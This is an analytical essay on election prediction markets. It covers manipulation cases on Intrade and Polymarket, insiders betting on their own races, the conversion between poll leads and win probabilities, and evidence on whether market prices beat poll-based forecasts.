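The large Romney buyer on Intrade lost $6.9 million. In the last two weeks of the campaign, this account placed about a third of all the money bet on Romney. For months, Intrade's price for Obama was 5 to 10 points below the price on Betfair, a larger exchange based in Britain.

Rothschild and Sethi could see how the trader held Obama's price in place on Intrade on election day. The trader had bid for tens of thousands of Romney contracts at about 30 cents on the dollar and offered to sell a similar number of Obama contracts at about 70. Obama's price could not rise above that level until other traders had bought everything on offer. His price on Betfair rose as the results came in, but on Intrade it barely moved for hours. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes. When the remaining orders disappeared at about 9 p.m., Obama's price on Intrade jumped to match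 Betfair's.

The trader's motive is unknown. A sincere believer in Romney could have bought his contracts more cheaply on Betfair, although that was difficult for Americans. Protecting investments against an Obama victory also seems an unlikely motive, because the stock market hardly reacted to changes in the candidates' chances that year. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader wanted to make Romney look competitive to help fundraising, morale and turnout. They doubt that it worked, since people noticed the price gap with Betfair at the time.

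In 2024 a French trader bet heavily on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at $45 million, while Crane and Strumpf cite a report of more than $30 million. Over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 cents, about 2.4 cents above Kalshi's and one to two cents above those at Betfair and the bookmakers. Nobody has established how much of that gap the trader caused. Sethi suggested at the time that manipulation was likely, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

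The trader told The Wall Street Journal that he had paid for private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he believed some Trump supporters would not admit their own preference. If the polls were good, his bets brought new information into the price. He made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won, but one correct result can't show that his method was sound.

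While they were betting, the Romney and Trump traders looked much the same from outside. Both bet heavily on one candidate and kept his price higher than on other exchanges. A reader who sees only the price can't tell whether a trader has better information than the polls provide or wants to mislead.

### Staff and candidates who bet on their own races

Campaign workers often see polls before the public does. In May 2026, a staffer on a statewide campaign in the South told NPR they had heard about an unreleased outside poll that had the candidate well ahead, while the market had the candidate behind by double digits. The staffer and some colleagues bought contracts, waited for the poll to come out and sold when the price rose.

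The staffer doubted the poll, which disagreed with the campaign's own numbers. The staffer was betting on how other traders would react to it, so the purchase pushed the price towards a result that the staffer didn't believe. Later, internal polling convinced the staffer that the candidate would win, and the staffer bet again. The second bet, unlike the first, brought private information about the race into the market. Early buying by insiders may therefore make a price more or less accurate.

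Jeff Le Riche, a former trial lawyer at the CFTC, told NPR that a staffer who trades on an unreleased poll could be breaking the law if they had a duty to keep it confidential. There are no clear examples of the agency prosecuting such a case. The Senate voted in 2026 to bar senators and their staff from prediction markets, but the ban doesn't cover campaign workers.

Some candidates have bet on themselves. In February 2026, Kalshi disclosed a case against a candidate for governor of California who had told supporters about his bet and encouraged them to bet too. In April, it suspended and fined three more users after finding that candidates had bet on their own campaigns.

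Motta and Ralston worry that a candidate's own bets could raise the price, attract favourable coverage and so persuade voters that the candidate is viable. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but in most of the small markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tested, a candidate could have raised their price by 5 points with a $100 bet. Motta and Ralston's claim that polls are not typically open to the same kind of meddling is less convincing, because campaigns can choose which polls to publish, and in Florida a candidate paid a pollster whose surveys named no sponsor. Still, publishing a misleading poll usually takes more money and effort than placing a $100 bet.

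In February the CFTC reminded exchanges that they may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A contract whose price moves 5 cents on a $100 trade seems unlikely to meet that standard.

### How long a push lasts

Early experiments suggested that false prices don't last long. In the 1990s the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them shortly before the start. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But racing bettors see similar contests every day and broadly agree on what the odds should be, which is seldom true of people betting on a primary.

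Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users trade a play currency that they could donate to charity as real money. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to push the price up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. Each push cost at most the equivalent of $2. They then compared the average prices in the three groups.

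| Time since the push | Share of the push that had disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 25% |
| 30 days | 31% |
| 60 days | 44% |

More than half of the effect was still there after two months. In markets that were still open by then, 59% of it remained.

Pushes faded faster in markets with more traders and in those with an outside forecast. After a week, 33% of the effect had gone in markets with more traders than the median, against 17% in those with fewer. Where the forecasting site Metaculus published its own estimate for the same question, 47% had gone, against 23% elsewhere. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, but they are consistent with theory. Traders who have no other source may treat the price itself as evidence and adjust their beliefs towards it, so they have less reason to move it back.

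These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Manifold sets prices by a formula rather than an order book. The results provide little evidence about a presidential election, but they are more relevant to a House primary with a few dozen traders. Rasooly and Rozzi also repeated the test for a week on markets that paid out in real money, pushing prices by 4 points, and prices again moved only part of the way back.

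Smart and colleagues studied much larger traders in a simulation. They created 100 well-informed artificial traders and one "whale", a rich trader who always valued the contract at 60 cents when its true value started at about 50. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for a price that has settled down:

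error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

With 40% of the money and a valuation that is 10 points too high, the whale adds 4 points to the price.

The 40% threshold falls as the whale's valuation becomes more extreme. By the same rule, a whale who behaves as if a 50-cent contract were worth 90 cents needs only 10% of the money to add the same 4 points, and a manipulator has no reason to be moderate. The simulated traders also received new and fairly accurate information about the true value at every step, whereas traders in a primary may wait weeks for the next poll. Errors lasted longer when the simulated traders were slow to change their minds or strongly followed the market price.

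### When correcting a false price pays

Defenders of prediction markets reply that a false price gives informed traders a chance to profit. Suppose Fox has a 50% chance of winning and a manipulator holds her price at 60 cents. "No" contracts then cost 40 cents and are worth 50 on average, a return of 25%. If informed traders can buy $1 million worth at that price, they can expect to make $250,000. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. In 2012, the people who bet against the Romney buyer split the $6.9 million he lost.

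This argument is strong when the market is large, but even then the correction can take time. Breaking through the wall of orders on Intrade at 7.30 on election night would have cost more than $100,000. Traders who saw the opportunity but had no money in their accounts could not deposit any fast enough.

In a small market, the reward for correcting a price may be too low to attract anyone. Suppose someone spends $100 on Fox contracts and pushes the price steadily from 50 to 55 cents. That buys about 190 contracts at an average of 52.5 cents. A trader who knows that Fox's chance is still 50% can sell the same number on the way back down, for an average profit of 2.5 cents each, or less than $5 in total before fees.

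To earn that $5, the trader must also know that 55 is wrong. If public polls are scarce, the trader may have to pay for a private one to find out. Few people would do that to correct a 5-cent error, so the price can stay wrong until somebody publishes a good poll or the votes come in.

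## Why a price cannot be counted as a poll

A market's price can't go into a polling average as one more poll, even if the market is busy and its traders are well informed. Prices and poll results are in different units, and the traders have usually seen the polls already.

### From a lead to a chance of winning

Suppose a candidate has 40% in a polling average and her contract trades at 80 cents. The mean of the two is 60, which is neither her expected vote share nor her chance of winning. A month later, as the primary approaches, the contract might trade at 90 cents. The mean would then be 65, even though her poll share is still 40%.

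To compare the two figures, a forecaster has to convert one of them into the other's units. For two candidates, a standard formula is

win probability = Φ(lead / σ).

Here σ is the typical error (standard deviation) of the lead as a forecast of the result. Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The formula assumes that polling errors follow a bell curve and favour neither candidate. If σ is 12 points, a 10-point lead is 0.83 standard deviations, and about 80% of a bell curve lies below that.

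| Lead | Win probability if σ = 6 | If σ = 12 | If σ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 75% | 63% | 59% |
| 10 points | 95% | 80% | 71% |
| 20 points | over 99% | 95% | 87% |

σ has to cover everything that can separate today's polls from the result, including voters who change their minds, so it is larger months before a vote than in the last week. In Morris's figures for past elections, a candidate with a 10-point lead wins a general election well over 95% of the time, which implies a σ below 6, and a primary about 70% of the time, which implies a σ of about 19.

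The formula can also convert a price into a lead, but only after assuming a value for σ. A price of 80 cents implies a lead of 5 points if σ is 6, 10 points if σ is 12 and 15 points if σ is 18. The change in lead that one cent represents also depends on the price. With σ at 12, going from 50 to 53 cents corresponds to about 1 point, and going from 95 to 98 cents to about 5. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* (Chernov, Elenev and Song, 2025) leaves safe states out of its model of the 2024 presidential election partly for this reason. If the Republican lead in Kansas fell from 30 points to 25, the Democrat's price would hardly move.

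Given a lead and a price, the formula gives the σ that traders seem to have assumed. Emerson's last poll of Michigan's Senate primary had El-Sayed 15 points ahead, and Kalshi gave him a 97% chance on the day before the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Together they imply a σ of about 8, much closer to a general election's than to a primary's. With a σ of 18, his chance would have been 80%. In Wisconsin, the last two public polls had Hong ahead by 22 and 25 points, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026). *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that her price was about 95 cents. That implies a σ of about 14, while a σ of 18 would have given her a 90% chance. Judging by the polls alone, traders were too sure of both races, especially Michigan's, though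 they may have had other reasons for confidence.

The conversion is harder with three or more candidates. In a two-way race without undecided voters, a 10-point lead means 55% to 45%. In a larger field it could mean 45% to 35% or 30% to 20%, so even a correct lead is not enough to work out anyone's vote share. The leader also has to beat every rival. Suppose σ is 12 for her lead over each of them, and the errors in the candidates' shares are independent and equally large. Her chance of winning is then 80% against one rival who is 10 points behind, 68% against two such rivals, and 61% against three.

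Forecasters usually handle a crowded field by simulating the election thousands of times, adding random errors to all the candidates' shares each time, and counting how often each candidate wins. They can apply a runoff rule in each simulation. A σ taken from Morris's 70% figure already partly accounts for a large field, because the figure reflects how often leaders won against all their rivals.

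### Counting the same polls twice

Suppose a forecaster does the conversion properly, so that the poll and the price each give an estimate of the lead. Averaging them still helps less than it seems to, because traders rely on polls and therefore tend to repeat their errors. If both estimates have an error variance of *v* and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

(*v* + *v* + 2ρ*v*) / 4 = *v*(1 + ρ) / 2.

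If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average has half the variance of either estimate. If ρ is 0.9, the variance of the average is 0.95*v*, so the second estimate adds almost nothing. Suppose the poll and the price both put a candidate 10 points ahead, each with a σ of 12. With ρ at 0.9, the average has a σ of 11.7, and her chance of winning is still 80%. Someone who treats the two as independent will think σ has fallen to 8.5 and her chance has risen to 88%.

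Averaging can even make the estimate worse than the price alone. If the price has a typical error of 10 points and the poll has one of 12, again with a correlation of 0.9, the average has an error of 10.7 points. The average counts the poll twice, once through the traders and once directly. If polls show a 10-point lead and traders have good reason to cut that to 4, an average of 7 undoes half of their correction.

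The 0.9 is only an illustration. The true correlation in primaries is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is high. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) found that election markets before scientific polling were surprisingly good at extracting information from campaigns, but that prices in more recent markets largely follow the polls. In Michigan, Polymarket's traders also bet on the size of El-Sayed's victory and expected at least 15 points. NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* points out that this mirrored the polls. Eddie Vale, a consultant who works with Crowley's campaign, told NOTUS that these were "much more reaction markets than prediction markets".

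A primary without polls also suggests that market prices depend on polling. Angie Nixon won Florida's 2026 Democratic primary for the Senate, but her contract on Kalshi had never traded above 11 cents before the result. Dayen gives the lack of polls as one reason for the low price.

Kalshi's head of communications, Elisabeth Diana, told NOTUS that the company's forecasts are a complement to polling and "an additional data point". That is fair if the price contains information the polls lack, but a reader can't tell from the price how much of its information is new.

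A poll can also move a price, and people may then cite the price as confirmation of the poll. Kalshi's *Political polling is dead long live prediction markets*, an opinion piece on the company's own site, mentions that Trump's price in 2024 briefly collapsed when the pollster Ann Selzer published a survey. The fake Los Angeles poll also moved Bass's price, but by less. A supporter could have cited the poll and the price as two signs of momentum, even though both probably came from one invented survey.

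Forecasting models can start the same loop. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast misread partial vote counts and for a short time gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The PredictIt price for a Republican win then rose above 50 cents, and US government bond yields briefly jumped. Anyone who checked the model against the market in those minutes would have found that they agreed, even though both were wrong.

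Traders also reinforce the loop by treating the price itself as evidence. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist David Rothschild argued that this habit keeps prices artificially stable when people don't trust the polls (Gelman, *Of polls and prediction markets*, 2016). They expected traders who noticed this to correct it. Until traders do, a price that stays at 80 cents for a week doesn't provide a week of new evidence that the probability is 80%.

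The loop can also include voters. Sean Clegg, an adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, said in the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that polls move the markets and that this influences strategic voting. If he is right, a misleading poll could win a candidate some real support by moving the price.

### What readers make of a win probability

Readers can confuse a vote share with a win probability even if nobody averages the two. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this on 4,151 Americans from a Pew Research Center panel. Each respondent read a forecast for an invented Senate race between two candidates, one of whom shared the respondent's views. Some saw that candidate's expected vote share (45% to 55%), some saw the matching chance of winning (13% to 87%), and some saw both. All then estimated the candidate's vote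 share and chance of winning. Their answers at the top of the range were as follows.

| What respondents saw | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% expected a win by about 29 points, roughly three times the 10-point lead behind the forecast. Those who saw the 55% thought the two candidates had nearly equal chances of winning.

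Some respondents mistook the win probability for the vote share. Among those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both figures. Printing the two together therefore seems to make this mistake less common, but respondents who saw both estimated the chance of winning less accurately than those who saw the probability alone.

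The two versions of the forecast were not quite equivalent, because half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, that margin means a candidate at 55% is almost certain to win, so an estimate of about 60% was even further off than the comparison with 87% suggests. Adding the margin of error did not change people's answers.

Westwood and colleagues then tested for an effect on turnout with a five-round game played by 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, made the team more likely to win. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it was defeated. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly drawn vote share and win probability for their team. When the win probability was 20 points away from 50%, 3.4% fewer players voted, and when it was 40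 points away, 6.9% fewer did.

The vote share had no detectable effect on turnout, and the researchers treat this contrast with the win probability as important. But the estimated effects per point were similar, at 0.17 for the probability and 0.13 for the vote share. The vote-share estimate was much less precise, at least partly because the shares stayed within 10 points of 50%. The game is therefore weak evidence that people respond differently to probabilities and vote shares, and better evidence that extreme numbers of either kind discourage voting. Win probabilities are extreme far more often than vote shares.

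Nate Silver argued that the paper should not have been published, because its respondents were underconfident when they saw a probability. The political scientist Matt Grossmann replied that people are bad at converting between win probabilities and margins, so they can lower a 75% chance to 65% and still picture a landslide. The table supports both arguments, since people who saw 87% put the chance of victory too low and the margin of victory too high.

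Nathaniel Rakich, an editor formerly at FiveThirtyEight, says in CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that people see a 70% chance and round it up to 100. Silver (2025), in *SBSQ #26*, calls that sort of claim an oversimplification, since people seem to understand a 70% chance of rain. The experiment complicates both views. People rounded down, as Silver would expect, but they still badly misjudged what the probability implied about the vote, an inference that a rain forecast doesn't require.

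The effect on real turnout is much less certain. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same misreading in their own experiments, but no significant effect on whether people said they would vote, in four studies with 854 participants in total. Urminsky also noted that the misreading is smallest in close races, where a few lost votes would matter most. The *Projecting Confidence* team replied that it is easy to say one will vote and not do it. In their own survey, 93% of people said they would vote, which left little room to detect a difference. Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He concluded that the two teams agreed about the effect on beliefs and that he did not know whether the effect could swing an election. None of these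 studies measured turnout in a real election.

The hypothetical Senate race in the survey by Westwood and colleagues had only two candidates, and a candidate's vote share and chance of winning were never more than 32 points apart, as with 55% and 87%. In a crowded primary the gap can be wider. A reader who mistook Allen's price of 80 cents for her poll share, which was 30%, would be off by 50 points.

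### What a price leaves out

A price contains none of the detail that makes a poll useful to a campaign. Jacob Perry, a Democratic strategist, told NOTUS that a good pollster asks about the economy, petrol prices and war and works out what is driving the vote, and that none of this is in Kalshi.

A poll's breakdown of voters can matter to other readers too. In New York's 12th district, Hart's March poll had Schlossberg narrowly ahead overall but far behind among voters who knew all four main candidates. A market price for Schlossberg might have reflected that weakness, but it could not have shown which voters he was weak with.

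A price also does not show how many voters are undecided. Hong's price could have been 95 cents whether voters had made up their minds or a third of likely voters had not chosen a major candidate, as in the Crowley campaign's internal poll.

Exchanges could list more detailed contracts, and some already offer them on the margin of victory. But each contract has to pay out on a fact that somebody can check. Official results give the candidates' totals but don't show how women or late deciders voted, and few primaries have exit polls.

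A price also lacks anything like a margin of error. An 80-cent price reflects doubt about who will win, but it doesn't show whether traders have good grounds for 80 rather than 65. Undark notes that prediction markets have no standardised estimates of uncertainty. Reporters can check how much money has changed hands and whether any trades look suspicious, but as CJR's article says, they have no real way to audit the reasons for a market's odds. With a poll, they can at least ask for the questionnaire and the weights.

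### Using a price and a poll together

A price and a poll can still be useful together, but an analyst first has to turn the poll into a forecast of the same event. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, objected to naive comparisons between the Iowa Electronic Markets and polls of current preferences.

In the invented five-candidate race, Allen leads by 14 points. With a σ of 18, that gives her a 78% chance, close to her price of 80 cents. If she traded at 60 cents instead, traders might have seen a private poll, the market might be so thin that nobody had bothered to correct the price, or the forecaster might have chosen the wrong σ. With a σ of 12, Allen's chance would be 88%, and the gap between poll and price would grow from 18 points to 28. A reader should therefore look for a large disagreement that remains under any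 reasonable choice of σ. For candidates with low prices, long-shot bias alone can create a gap.

An analyst can combine the two forecasts instead of comparing them. Rothschild (2015), in *Combining forecasts for elections*, forecast presidential and Senate elections separately from polls, background data and prediction markets, then merged the results. All three forecasts were probabilities of victory, so the units matched. An analyst still has to choose how much weight to give each forecast, preferably using a record of many earlier contests.

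Chernov and colleagues modeled polls and prices together, with the true lead in each of ten states as an unknown. In their model, a polling average is the true lead plus an error that can last for weeks. A price is the probability of winning, Φ(expected lead on election day / standard deviation of that lead), also with some error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They estimated the path of true leads that best fits both series, while allowing similar states to move together. They also included economic data, which explained very little.

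On 25 October 2024, the model gave Trump an 84% chance of winning the presidency. The same state forecasts would have given him 97% if the model had treated the states as unrelated. Chernov and colleagues report that their forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price in all ten states and in the national race. Trump won eight of the ten states, losing Minnesota and Virginia to Kamala Harris, but part of their discussion credits him with nine. The larger problem is that most of the close states went the same way in this one election, so a model could do well just by being more confident than the market that Trump would win.

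The model also assumes that errors in prices are unrelated to errors in polls, because it needs this to separate a real change in opinion from a polling error. UCLA Anderson Review's *Prediction Markets + Polls + Economic Indicators*, a summary of an earlier version, presents this assumed independence as the reason that combining prices and polls works. But if traders believe a mistaken poll, the price will contain the same mistake, and the model will treat their agreement as evidence that the poll was right. In Michigan and Wisconsin in 2026, polls and prices both leaned too far towards the same candidate.

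Better evidence that a price can be improved comes from an experiment by the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The team randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market on 113 questions about world events, such as whether Angela Merkel would win re-election. Volunteers had to state their own estimate of the probability before placing an order. The researchers scored the forecasts by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

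| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Weighted and adjusted stated probabilities | 0.105 |

The third forecast gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100%. Its advantage over the price could be due to chance, but averaging the two gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone. The same people had produced both figures with the same information, yet the price did not reflect everything they knew.

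The stated probabilities helped most when buyers and sellers were far apart on price and when the event was months away, as in many primary markets. However, the volunteers were competing for status rather than money, and most had postgraduate training. Because they were giving their own forecasts, the result supports averaging a price with other forecasts of the same event, but not with the percentage of voters who back a candidate.

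Silver rejects even the careful version. In a post from around the time of the Wisconsin upset, which Grigera Naón quotes, he called prediction markets "cool" but said they aren't a good substitute for polls and don't belong in models. He has interests on both sides, since he advises Polymarket and sells forecasts based on polls. An older interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on the Supreme Court and the Underrated Stat*, suggests one reason for his view, as he said there that he would rather provide information for other people to aggregate than aggregate it himself.

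Leaving prices out of election models makes sense if traders read those models, as they evidently did on election night in 2018. Traders can then learn from the model, and readers can check the market against a separate figure. If the model used prices and traders followed the model, an error in the model or the market price could keep passing back and forth between them.

Someone who only wants the most accurate single number has less reason to accept Silver's rule. If past elections show that prices add information, leaving them out discards it. For a presidential election, a forecaster may have enough polls and trading to estimate how much weight to give a price. A House primary may have only four polls, a few dozen traders and no earlier contest like it, so the weight would be a guess. In that case it is safer to convert the poll's lead into a probability, state the σ and print the result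 next to the price.

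## Whether prices have beaten poll-based forecasts

Researchers have compared prediction-market prices with election polls for decades, and their conclusions have depended heavily on how they made the comparison. A fair comparison uses forecasts from the same dates, because every method becomes more accurate as election day approaches. It also converts the polls into probabilities before comparing them with prices, scores both by a stated rule, and covers many contests whose results don't depend on one another.

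*Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) compared Polymarket's daily probability of a Trump victory in 2024 with his average support in that day's polls, without converting that support into a probability of winning. Its conclusion that Polymarket was superior, particularly in swing states, rests largely on comparing these two different quantities.

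### How to score a probability

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the candidates to whom a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance win. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster's score improves with better calibration and also with telling safe favourites from shaky ones.

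Suppose three people forecast 20 primaries. Ten of the primaries have a strong favourite, and the favourite wins nine of them. The other ten are close, and the favourite wins five.

| Forecaster | Chance given to strong favourites | Chance given to favourites in close races | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 0.170 |
| Carla | 99% | 50% | 0.174 |

Ann is well calibrated, since 14 of her 20 favourites win, but she can't tell the two kinds of race apart. Ben is equally well calibrated and can tell them apart. Each strong favourite who wins adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to Ben's total, and the one who loses adds 0.81. Carla is overconfident, because a tenth of the candidates she calls nearly certain to win lose, but she still scores better than Ann. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

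### The Iowa markets

The oldest dispute concerns the Iowa Electronic Markets, whose vote-share contracts use the same units as polls. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared their prices with 964 national polls from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. The price was closer than the poll to the final two-party vote 74% of the time. The average error was 1.82 points for prices and 3.37 for polls. More than 100 days before the election, it was 2.65 points for prices and 4.49 for polls.

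Berg and Nelson were directors of the exchange, but their main critics, Erikson and Wlezien, objected to the use of raw polls, not to the figures. Early leads usually shrink, and forecasters can allow for this. Erikson and Wlezien used earlier elections, going back to 1952, to estimate how support in the polls translated into votes on each of the last 200 days of a campaign. At the start of that period, each point above 50% in the polls was worth less than 0.4 points on election day. By the end it was worth about 0.8. A candidate with 60% in the spring should therefore expect no more than about 54% of the vote, before a correction that usually favours the president's party.

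| Forecast of the two-party vote, 1988–2004 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Latest poll, unadjusted | 4.46 points |
| Iowa market price | 2.41 points |
| Latest poll, adjusted for its date | 2.13 points |
| Adjusted polls, averaged over a week | 1.7 points |

Most of the market's advantage over polls came from allowing for leads that fade, and a simple formula could make that adjustment slightly better. The remaining difference is small, and the adjusted daily polls were more accurate than the market in only three of the five elections.

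The polls did much better against contracts on who would win. Erikson and Wlezien turned the adjusted polls into probabilities for the four elections from 1992 to 2004 and found that these were closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. Traders had given the trailing candidate too much of a chance. Someone who bought one contract a day on whichever candidate the polls suggested was underpriced would have made 15%. But all of these daily comparisons rest on only four election outcomes.

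Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, extended the comparison to 16 presidential elections between 1936 and 2008, using prices from the end of each campaign. Prices added no detectable information to the last week's polls. The betting odds correlated more closely with the polls (0.86) than with the vote (0.65). In 1948, when the polls wrongly had Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman, Dewey's price was 89 cents. Final polls of a presidential race leave traders little to add, so this is a hard test for a market.

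*Prediction markets vs polls*, a study of the 2008 and 2012 elections, found that markets beat the polls in both and that adjusting the polls did not help them. Erikson and Wlezien themselves cite Rothschild's work on state races in 2008, which favoured markets after he had corrected the prices for bias.

Berg and colleagues used raw polls because they wanted evidence that would apply where nobody has a long history of polls from which to build an adjustment, as in a House primary. Their result suggests that a price might beat a naive reading of the polls there, but the Iowa traders had a long history of presidential campaigns to learn from, which traders in a House primary lack.

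### November 2024

Crane and Strumpf ran the broadest comparison for 2024. They scored five markets and three poll-based models every day from 7 October to 5 November, and scored other contests on the days in that period when Kalshi listed them.

| Forecaster | President, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
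| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

Every market beat every model in the national race, and the four markets without tight caps on stakes did so comfortably. Kalshi also beat both available models in each of the seven battleground states. The exchanges and FiveThirtyEight nearly tied in the Senate races, and FiveThirtyEight clearly beat the exchanges in the House districts.

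Kalshi supplied the trading records for this study, and the company benefits if people trust its prices. That matters less for these scores than for the findings about individual traders, because other researchers can largely check the scores against published prices and forecasts.

The bigger limitation is that the national column depends on one result. Because Trump won, each daily forecast that gave him a chance of *p* scored (1 − *p*)². Kalshi's average of about 57% gives roughly 0.185, and a forecast of 50% gives 0.25. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.33 for Kalshi, 0.35 for Polymarket and 0.25 for the models, putting the markets last.

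It would take hundreds of elections to separate forecasts this close together. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, *p*, and another is always off by *g*. The second one's Brier score is worse by *g*² on average, but the difference varies from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 2*g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For the expected difference to exceed its 95% margin of error, the number of independent contests must be at least

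*n* = 1.96² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *g*².

With a true probability of 57% and a rival forecast of 50%, that is about 770.

The state results aren't independent tests. Trump won all seven battlegrounds, and whatever made the polls underestimate him in Pennsylvania probably did the same in Michigan. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the battleground and Senate results are largely one national outcome counted many times. Their 30 daily forecasts of the presidential race aren't independent either, since all of them resolved on the same night.

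*Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* puts a number on how little one election should change anyone's mind. Before the vote, its author was 90% sure that the forecasting site Metaculus, at about 50% for Trump, was right and Polymarket was wrong. If Polymarket's figure was about 60%, Trump's victory lowers that confidence to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 88%.

The record in other election years is mixed. In 2020, according to *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021), a market was significantly more accurate than a statistical model in the spring and somewhat less accurate from September. In 2022, according to the post *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), the polls were very accurate on average, while market prices pointed to a Republican wave that never came. The post suggests bettors had followed the conventional wisdom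 that the president's party does badly in midterms.

### Betting on a model

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that average daily Brier scores can reward a bad model. Silver Bulletin's 2024 forecast is an example. After the Democratic convention in August, the model lowered Harris's chance to offset an expected temporary boost in her polls. The boost didn't appear, so Trump's chance drifted up for two weeks and then back down. Readers could see that the adjustment would wear off. But because Trump won, overstating his chance improved the model's average score.

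Their alternative is to imagine a trader who believes the model and bets against the market. During the August drift, this trader would have bought Trump contracts as the model rose and sold them as it fell. If the market price had not moved, the trader would have earned nothing from those trades.

Sethi and colleagues applied this test to the same three models and to Polymarket's prices from early August to election day. The contests were the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. None of the models made money on the main presidential contract, but some beat the market convincingly in less prominent races.

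Crane and Strumpf used a simpler version, in which the trader buys one contract a day on the side the model favours at Kalshi's price. Nationally, someone who believed one of the models lost between 92 cents and the full dollar for every dollar staked. Those losses aren't decisive, because a trader whose model gave 50% when Trump's price was 57 cents bought Harris day after day. At 43 cents each, those contracts would have returned a profit of about 133% if she had won. Someone who believed Polymarket made 73 cents per dollar on Kalshi, mainly because Polymarket was higher on Trump. Measuring betting profits can deal with the August drift, but the results still come from only one election.

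Gelman, who helped build The Economist's model, made the same point in a blog post also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He believes the model would have scored better if the team had adopted a design proposed by his colleague Ben Goodrich. If one modelling choice can change the ranking, the ranking is weak evidence about models in general. He thinks it more useful to ask where each method should do better. Markets could price the chance that Joe Biden would withdraw from the race, which the models did not include. Models are better for estimating how far one surprising poll of Iowa should shift the forecast for every other state.

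### What "better than chance" leaves out

The figures in *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) sound much less favourable to the markets. Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, and report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

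Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that, under the measure, a market in effect passes if its price was on the right side of 50 cents. So a price of 51 cents counts the same as one of 99. A pass rate of 67% might even be ideal, because a third of the favourites should lose if they all trade at 67 cents and the prices are well calibrated.

The measure would be particularly misleading in a crowded primary. Suppose that in the five-candidate race Allen trades at 45 cents, everyone else trades lower, and Baker wins. Four of the five contracts are on the right side of 50 cents, a pass rate of 80%, even though the market's favourite lost.

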